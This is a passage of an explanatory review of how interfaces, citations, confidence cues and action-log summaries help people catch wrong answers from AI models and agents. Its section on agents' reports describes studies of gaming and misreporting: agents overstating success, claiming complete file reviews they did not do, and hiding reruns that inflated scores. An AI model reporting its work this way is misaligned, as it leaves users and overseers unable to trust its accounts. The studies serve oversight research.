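The main measure was the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed, counting only cases where their first answer had differed from the advice. A ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell good advice from bad. On the logic questions, only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly. With highlights or implicit answers, people followed bad advice less often, but they seemed to follow good advice less often too, and they took significantly longer with implicit answers. On the jars, nothing clearly improved the ratio.

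Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and participants rated it worst. Bo and colleagues hadn't told them that the colours came from token probabilities. Someone who thinks a red word marks a doubtful claim will spend time checking what may only be unusual wording.

The same disclaimer appeared under good and bad advice, so it is odd that it helped people tell the two apart. It could have led people to check more, or the result could be due to chance, because the study made many comparisons and used only two logic questions. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. None of the three versions significantly changed how many logic questions people got right.

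### How well current models know their limits

Models can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. The rates for autumn 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

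| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates are shares of the questions that each model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an 11% rate on the remaining 42% means that about 5% of its responses were wrong guesses. When it gave an answer, it was right about 93% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score suggests that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, if the score is the share right minus the share wrong, as the Gemini results imply. It would then have answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but only about 79% of the answers it gave would be right. A user who can't check facts may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, which gets fewer questions right but declines to answer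 more often.

A low guessing rate doesn't by itself show that a model is good. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as guessing least on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. The test also covers only factual questions. An agent that declines to guess a historical date may still misread a price table without showing doubt.

### The agent's track record

Instead of a confidence score for one output, an interface could show the agent's record on similar tasks. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, the agent got the aquarium question right in only 2 of 12 finished attempts. A parent who knew this would put the chance of a mistake at about 83%, rather than the 20% assumed in the earlier example. A check that catches half of all mistakes would then be worth about $42, enough to justify even forty minutes reading the action log. With only 12 attempts,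 the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 45%, but the parent would be right to check at any of those rates.

A track record depends on results, so an overconfident model can't inflate it. But every output of the same kind gets the same figure. The parent can use it to judge how wary to be in general, but not to tell a good answer about aquarium passes from a bad one. A product could combine track records with confidence scores by showing how often the agent was right in the past when it reported 95% confidence.

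Deciding which past tasks count as similar is also hard. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 students in their smaller study that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. That figure combined DCNet's 87.9% on a standard set of puzzles with Claude's 10 correct answers out of 16, so it was too low for DCNet and too high for Claude. The AI was right in only about 52% of the 206 decisions where a student had first chosen a different answer, judging from the paper's percentages. People are most likely to consult a track record when they disagree with an output, and an average over all tasks can greatly overstate the AI's accuracy in those cases.

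General rankings of models are an even less reliable guide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Records also go out of date when a company replaces the model. Artificial Analysis published the 50% guessing rate for GPT-6 Astra on 28 October 2026 and the 59% rate for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than three weeks later.

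## Do sources and citations help people catch wrong answers?

Links to accurate sources help people reject some wrong answers, but not many. In the largest experiment covered here, people accepted 80.5% of the wrong answers that had no links and 72.6% of those that did. Most people never opened a link. In real products, many links also lead to pages that don't support the sentence beside them.

### What a source adds to an explanation

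A model writes an explanation to fit its answer, so the two tend to agree even when the answer is wrong. A cited source is more independent. The aquarium wrote its price page before the parent asked anything, so its prices don't depend on the agent's answer, and the parent can check the page to catch a wrong price. The source is still only partly independent, because the agent chooses which pages to cite, and a page can be wrong or out of date.

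A citation exposes an error only if the cited page exists, it addresses the exact claim, and the reader looks at it. A product can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### What good links do

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The researchers gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, people saw an answer from "Theta", a made-up AI system, and then gave their own. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

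Theta was wrong on four of the eight questions. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links. Everyone saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta. The last two columns are calculated from the first two with the signal detection formulas.

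| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two values of d′ are negative because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. Wrong answers therefore often looked more plausible than right ones. The differences between the rows matter more than the values themselves.

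Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers from Theta, the AI, whether they were right or wrong. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones (p = 0.002 for the difference between the two effects when there was no explanation). When people had links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. At these acceptance rates, links with an explanation lead to more correct decisions than links alone if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

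Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported a yes answer to the Brazil question but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Because only three explanations were contradictory, something else about those questions could account for part of the gap. If the effect is real, a product that removes contradictions from its explanations may also remove a useful warning sign.

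### Most people don't open the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When people opened a link, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Some of this gap may be because careful people click more. People opened a link and then rejected the answer in only about 57 (9%) of the 616 cases where a wrong answer came with links.

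People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose the three links at random from a longer list, so the page someone opened may not have contained the fact needed to check the answer, or that fact may have been hard to find.

People may click even less when nobody has given them a task. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied with their searches.

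Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90. This happened even though the links mostly led to accurate information, which should have made people doubt the wrong answer.

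*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them seem to have noticed when a source didn't fit.

### How often real citations hold up

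Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited pages exist. Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 5% and 18% of links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so those pages probably never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which cited about 113 links per question, did worst. Software can catch most of these failures. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link-checking tool, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

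Making sure that a cited page supports the claim is much harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. They then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the facts |
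|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens a link only to check that it leads to a relevant page will therefore almost always be reassured. More searching made the citations less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who checked only those things would not have noticed the decline.

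These figures may overstate how often citations fail. An AI judge did the scoring, and the researchers counted a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may involve sentences the link was never meant to support. Newer models may also cite more accurately.

Results from other audits vary widely. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 small claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7.0%. Claims that cited more credible sources weren't noticeably more faithful to the cited pages.

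*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% didn't support it. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across research agents.

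The audits used different questions and different standards for support, so their percentages can't be used to rank the systems. AI Overviews are also much shorter than research reports, so there are fewer chances to cite the wrong page for a fact.

A claim can be true even if the page cited for it doesn't support it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that AI search engines often cited an irrelevant page when another page on their own list of sources supported the statement. A reader who checks only the cited page might reject a correct answer.

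### A genuine link beside a wrong number

Suppose the agent tells the parent that four visits would cost $285 in day tickets and an annual pass for the family costs $200, so the pass would save $85. It links the pass price to the aquarium's membership page. (These prices are invented.) The link opens, the page is about annual passes, and $200 appears on it. But $200 is the price for one adult and their children. A pass that covers two adults costs $290, which is $5 more than the day tickets.

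A parent who opens the page and searches for "$200" will find it and may stop there. If the agent instead shows the passage beside its claim, "One adult and up to four children: $200 a year," a parent who knows that two adults are going can easily see the mismatch. In the earlier model, the quotation cuts checking time from perhaps three minutes to ten seconds, or from $1.50 to about 8 cents at $30 an hour. It also raises the chance of catching the error, because it puts the words "one adult" where the parent is already looking.

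The saving is larger for long reports. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link. At that rate, checking 113 links would take almost two hours.

Software should copy the quoted passage from the source page, because a model that writes the quotation itself can invent one that supports its answer. The passage also needs enough context. If "one adult" appears only in the heading of a price table, the extract "Annual pass: $200" would be genuine but misleading.

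*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines research systems in which several AI agents pass information along. One agent searches, another takes notes and another assembles the report. In two of these systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the sampled word-for-word extracts had lost important context, but 70.8% and 46.6% of the sampled sentences in the notes contained an unsupported statement or a citation mistake.

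The researchers then told the agent that assembles the report not to use uncited information, and they replaced the notes with raw extracts. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by only 5%, so better material doesn't stop that agent from making mistakes.

None of these studies tested whether people catch more errors with quotations than with plain links. The closest evidence is the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people who read Wikipedia passages were much better at judging claims than people who saw only the claim. A quotation can't show readers a cheaper ticket that the agent never looked for. If the aquarium later changes its prices, readers will need a saved copy of the page to check what the agent saw.

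### Matching every claim to its evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer about a set of scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the papers. It marks the claims that have no match. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, which a plain link or quotation can't reveal.

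Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. The simpler interface showed the original passage when they clicked a sentence in the answer. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft that an AI had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They could ask the AI about the papers as they worked.

People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, averaging 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7 (d = 0.44, p = 0.015; d here is the difference in standard deviations, not the d′ used above). Reliance hardly differed, at 0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the person left the draft unchanged (p = 0.313).

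Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several reasons why people became more wary but did not edit more. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and some people found its screen cluttered. Learning to use it may have taken attention away from the draft. PaperTrail may also have reassured some people and alarmed others, so that the effects cancelled out. The researchers argue, too, that people rely on quick judgements when checking is hard, and that participants never learned whether their edits had made the text more accurate.

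These explanations are plausible, but the measure of reliance is also a problem because it is based on how many words people changed. Someone who corrected the one wrong figure in the draft would score close to 1, indicating heavy reliance, while someone who rewrote the draft for style and missed the error would score much lower. We therefore can't tell from the study whether PaperTrail helped people catch mistakes.

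The drop in trust is also hard to interpret. People found PaperTrail less usable, and those who rated its usability lower also tended to trust the AI less (a correlation of 0.73). Some of the lost trust may come from irritation with the interface rather than healthy doubt about the AI. And because both interfaces showed evidence from the papers, the result is little help in judging whether showing sources is better than showing none.

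### Saying when there is no source

A product can also tell people when an answer lacks a source. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. They showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant passages, while the other either covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory alone.

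People chose which of two answers they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of each. They picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the explanations and in 165 afterward. Depending on the question, the explanation listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or indicated whether the answer left out important aspects. Answers the AI gave from memory came with a notice that they had no traceable origin.

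This is a large change, but the notices nearly told people which answer was worse, and they were always true. A real product would have to detect reliably when its own answer lacked support. The sample was also narrower than it looks, because six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

Even with the explanations, people didn't favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and several dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. Sources carried more weight on factual matters, which include the price of an aquarium pass. If the agent found no page that says whether a two-year-old pays, saying so plainly would help the parent more than linking to the aquarium's home page.

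## Can a summary of an agent's steps replace the full log?

A summary takes less time to read than an action log, but it can leave out the step that went wrong. In two small experiments with finished web tasks, people missed between 35% and 61% of the wrong answers, whichever display they used. Summaries also tend to draw on the agent's own account of its work, and agents often overstate what they have done.

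### What the log contains

The software that runs an agent records every tool call, such as a click or a command, and its result in the action log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares the log with the plan the agent states beforehand and the report it writes at the end. The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log, so a reader can use the log to check both.

Interfaces often make it hard to tell a record of what happened from the agent's own account of it. Magentic-UI, for example, puts the model's descriptions next to screenshots of the browser. A screenshot of a shopping cart is good evidence of what was in the cart, while the sentence "added three items to the cart" is only the agent's claim.

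*Plans They Abandon* covers 5,851 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The logs averaged about 65 tool calls each, and the final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model reconstructing the kinds of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

A summary is supposed to leave some details out. Someone deciding whether to accept a code change doesn't need to know that the agent opened the same file twice. But reports on sessions that people later had to correct left out about as much as other reports, so readers couldn't treat missing detail as a warning sign. And the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. If an agent planned to look up every ticket price but guessed one, the guess would be hard to spot in such a report.

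Checking a summary costs less than checking the full log but may be less likely to expose a mistake. With the parent's earlier figures (a one-in-five chance of a $100 mistake, and time worth $30 an hour), reading the log for twenty minutes costs $10, which is worthwhile only if it would expose more than half of all mistakes. Reading a summary for one minute costs 50 cents, which is worthwhile if it would expose more than one mistake in 40. A summary can be worth reading even if it exposes very few mistakes, as long as the reader doesn't treat a summary that shows no mistakes as proof that the output is right.

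### What people missed in the full display

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first, participants used the existing display with three tasks running at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out the saving from aquarium passes. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read every step.

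Of the finished attempts, one of nine went wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task, and ten of twelve on the aquarium question. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote that it had added three items, and the participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the page.

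The agent's most common fault in the aquarium task was using an estimate for the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find the real one. This happened in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none of them went on to get the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long or repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, or looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. This habit offers little protection against an estimated ticket price, because the resulting saving looks as plausible as a real one. Participants also didn't always check a problem they had noticed. One saw that the agent was "not on the official website" but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

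The study shows that a consequential error can go through even when people have a complete record, with screenshots, in front of them. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that the display caused these mistakes.

### Three summaries compared

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study. The full log stayed available beside each summary. The designs were:

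- a flowchart, with the agent's main actions in boxes joined by arrows;
- a cited summary, a short text that gave the answer and the reasons for it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots;
- a specification, which combined a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right with a list of assumptions the agent had made.

Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The counts in brackets are calculated from the paper's percentages.

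| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task | Times people consulted the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds | 2 |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds | 8 |

The specification did best, but the evidence for its lead is weak. By a rough calculation, the gap of 26 percentage points between 39% and 65% has a margin of error of about 28 points either way. The tasks also differed between designs, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. People could also answer "insufficient information", which the researchers counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with the cited summary but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs.

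Participants spent over two minutes longer per task with the specification and went back to the log more often. Some found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. This confusion may have helped if it made them look things up in the log, so part of the specification's advantage could come from the log.

Nobody in this study judged answers from the log alone, so the study can't show that any of the summaries is more useful than the log. Participants liked the original display least overall. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the original ranked first on average because of its detail.

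### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

A sensible plan is poor evidence that an answer is right, because it can also lead to a wrong one. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show four steps: find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, find the price of annual passes, and subtract. It would look the same whether the agent found every price or made up a ticket price, so it gives people no reason to check that step.

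An overview of the process can reveal a missing step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant saw from the flow of decisions that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. People seem to compare the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken, which helps them notice a bad plan but not mistakes in carrying out a good one.

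Evidence can reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers without opening all the screenshots, because each criterion had one attached. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had missed something.

### A checklist linked to the log

The third study was a controlled comparison with twelve new participants. Each judged eight finished runs by an agent using GPT-5, four with a version of the existing display and four with a new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. One wrong answer put the saving from annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art at $195 for a group of five, but the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely.

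The new interface kept the full log and added a checklist of requirements, with a green tick for those the agent had met, a yellow question mark for unknown ones and a red cross for contradicted ones. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the matching passage in the log and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48), which is too small a change to mean much. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people caught with each display, but readers can work this out from its averages.

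| | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. It may have helped them catch errors faster, but with 13 cases for each interface, the difference could be due to chance.

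The change in confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, people felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of their mistakes. With the new interface, that difference in confidence disappeared. This result comes from only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and the confidence interval for the effect barely excludes zero, so it needs repeating with more people.

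Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This would reduce any difference in results between the two displays, so it may have hidden a real benefit. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people wouldn't make that effort for everyday tasks. Their participants were also more technical than most users, and probably more wary, since half of the answers were wrong.

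### Where the ticks come from

The researchers added the ticks and annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported in the log that it had met a requirement, they still gave that requirement a green tick. This makes the study more realistic, because a product that generates the checklist from the agent's text would make the same mistake.

In the failed pizza order, a checklist built this way would have ticked "all three items are in the cart". The tick would repeat the agent's false sentence but look like confirmation from a second source. It could do more harm than the sentence, because a busy reader might take it as the result of an inspection and skip the screenshot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident".

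Participants tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the twelve participants verified calculations, and several compared the screenshots with the text, but missed errors elsewhere. If the agent correctly multiplies a wrong ticket price, checking the multiplication will reassure the reader without revealing the error.

### How far agents' reports can be trusted

Many users read only the agent's final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports against the logs of the work, using the same collection of programming sessions as *Plans They Abandon*. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

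They also classified the errors in 339 claims from cases where a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. The rest mostly misreported what it had observed, credited work to the wrong place or gave faulty technical explanations.

The false claims often appeared beside real work. In one session, the agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was unfinished. In another, the agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page kept requesting only 100. A reader who checked only the test results or the new limit would have found them correct and missed the failure.

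Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 679 of the reports (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One agent told a user it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that it hadn't updated one of them. We can't tell from these figures how often the problem happens, because people rarely post about agents that report accurately.

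Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as checking whether a payment service was ready for release. The files all fitted within what each model could read at once, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers then used software to identify from the log which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line counted as covering a whole file.

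Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The final response described the review as complete in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in only 152. Even if the final response claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where the agent covered every file, fewer than half of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects the researchers had planted in the material. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that some defects might remain. The five jobs were demanding by design, so these rates don't carry over to short tasks like comparing ticket prices.

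A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better training method. Both struggled, and both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Claude Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye write that the reports "weren't directly untrue", but the researchers had to check every result.

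Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, because graders can't always tell a finished task from a convincing report of one.

Comparing a report with a log is tedious for a person, but software can do some of it. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. With a procedure built around the known patterns, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team defined the patterns and labelled the reports, which probably helped the procedure score well. But an AI judge in *Plans They Abandon* was far too lenient. Among claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a human reader had found unsupported.

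### Choosing the moments that matter

Before language-model agents, researchers had a similar problem with programs that learned to play games. Watching hundreds of games takes too long, and most moments are dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed showing people a few short clips of the moments when the choice of action mattered most.

Their method uses the program's own estimates of how good each action is. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the total future reward the program expects if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The importance of the situation is the gap between the best action and the worst:

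I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all available actions a.

Suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, where going left is worth 1,000 points and going right is worth 980. The importance of that moment is the difference, 20. If there is a ghost just to the left, going left might be worth 300 and going right 1,000, so the importance is 700. HIGHLIGHTS would choose the moment with the ghost. In the experiments, it went through 50 simulated games and kept five clips, replacing the least important one whenever it found a more important moment. A variant compared each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, to avoid showing five near-identical escapes.

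Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Pac-Man players that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Forty people saw clips of two players at a time and chose which one should play for them, earning a ten-cent bonus for picking the better player. They picked the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips (an odds ratio of 2.38) or with clips from the start of play (12.09). An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied clips helped further when the two players were close in ability.

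People's confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy either. When they compared the players with 400 and 2,000 games of training, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out.

Like the green ticks, the method relies on the program's own judgement. A badly trained player may not recognise a dangerous moment, so the summary may omit it. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two players who act alike in the most important moments can look equally good even if their overall ability differs greatly. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS for comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

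HIGHLIGHTS helps someone decide which game-playing program to use, or how much freedom to give it. Its clips come from many games and show how the program tends to behave, but they don't show whether the program made a mistake in the game just finished. The parent has one answer from one run, and even a good agent can misread a price. Language-model agents also don't normally assign a value to every possible click, so the formula can't be applied to them directly.

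A summary might be able to replace the full log if it keeps the steps that could affect the result and omits those that couldn't. For example, a summary of the aquarium run could leave out that the agent closed a cookie banner, which couldn't affect the saving, and show that it estimated the child's ticket price, which could change the saving by tens of dollars.

### Making the log easier to search

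Another approach keeps the whole log and arranges it better. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for people who run several agents for hours at a time. The display separates reasoning from tool calls, shows how long the agent spent on each activity and previews the files the agent produced.

Eight people answered questions about two long runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard display for the same agent. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the standard display (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard display, though one very low score with the standard display accounts for part of that gap.

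To answer the questions, people had to find facts in the log, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and the researchers told them where to look. Nobody had to decide whether the agent's work was right. With a display like this, a parent could quickly find the price the agent used for a child's ticket, but they would first have to suspect it was worth looking up.

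## What evidence lets a person check an agent's work directly?

A person can check an agent's work directly by looking at what the answer depends on, such as a web page as the agent saw it, the result of a test, or a computer-verified proof. This usually takes less effort than redoing the task, and it doesn't rely on the agent describing its work accurately. But each kind of evidence catches only some errors, and people can easily overestimate how much it covers. In an experiment with a coding agent, most people who missed a hidden fault were confident that their program was right.

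### An account of the work and the work itself

In an example from *HANSEL*, an agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It searched a property website for apartments in Highland Park, which is a different city, but it correctly chose the student filter and sorted the results by price.

A summary such as "searched for student apartments and sorted them by price" would be true but wouldn't reveal that the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A link might open the website without the agent's filters, so the student would have to repeat the search. If the page instead opens with the agent's settings and highlights "Highland Park, MI" in the search box, the student only has to compare two place names to notice the mistake. They can then change the location to "Detroit", keep the other settings and find the right apartment.

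### How HANSEL rebuilds the pages

The HANSEL researchers first measured how much of an action log a reader needs. Two of them spent about 20 hours going through the logs of 96 web tasks by hand. They counted a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or check the answer, such as one that showed a search query, a filter or a price. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages per task. Only a quarter of the steps and 42% of the pages were evidence. The rest were mostly failed searches, abandoned plans and routine actions such as scrolling or loading a homepage.

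HANSEL uses the log to rebuild the pages that matter:

1. It converts the log to a standard format, in which each step records what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the question, the answer and the log, then selects the pages behind the answer. It also picks out the exact words or settings that matter on each page.
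4. Software opens each selected page in a live browser and repeats the agent's clicks, filters and scrolling.
5. The software highlights the chosen words and settings in red.

The model selected 227 pages, of which about 182 (80.2%) were evidence according to the researchers' labels. It found 86.3% of all the evidence pages and missed about 29. Of the 532 passages it extracted, 446 were valid. Some of the others weren't on the page because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content.

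A missing page is a bigger problem than an irrelevant one, which wastes only a little time, because it can hide an error. The model also has instructions to leave out plans that the agent abandoned, so if the agent saw a cheaper apartment early on and then forgot about it, the page that showed it might not appear. And because the pages are live, the reader sees today's price, which may differ from the one the agent used.

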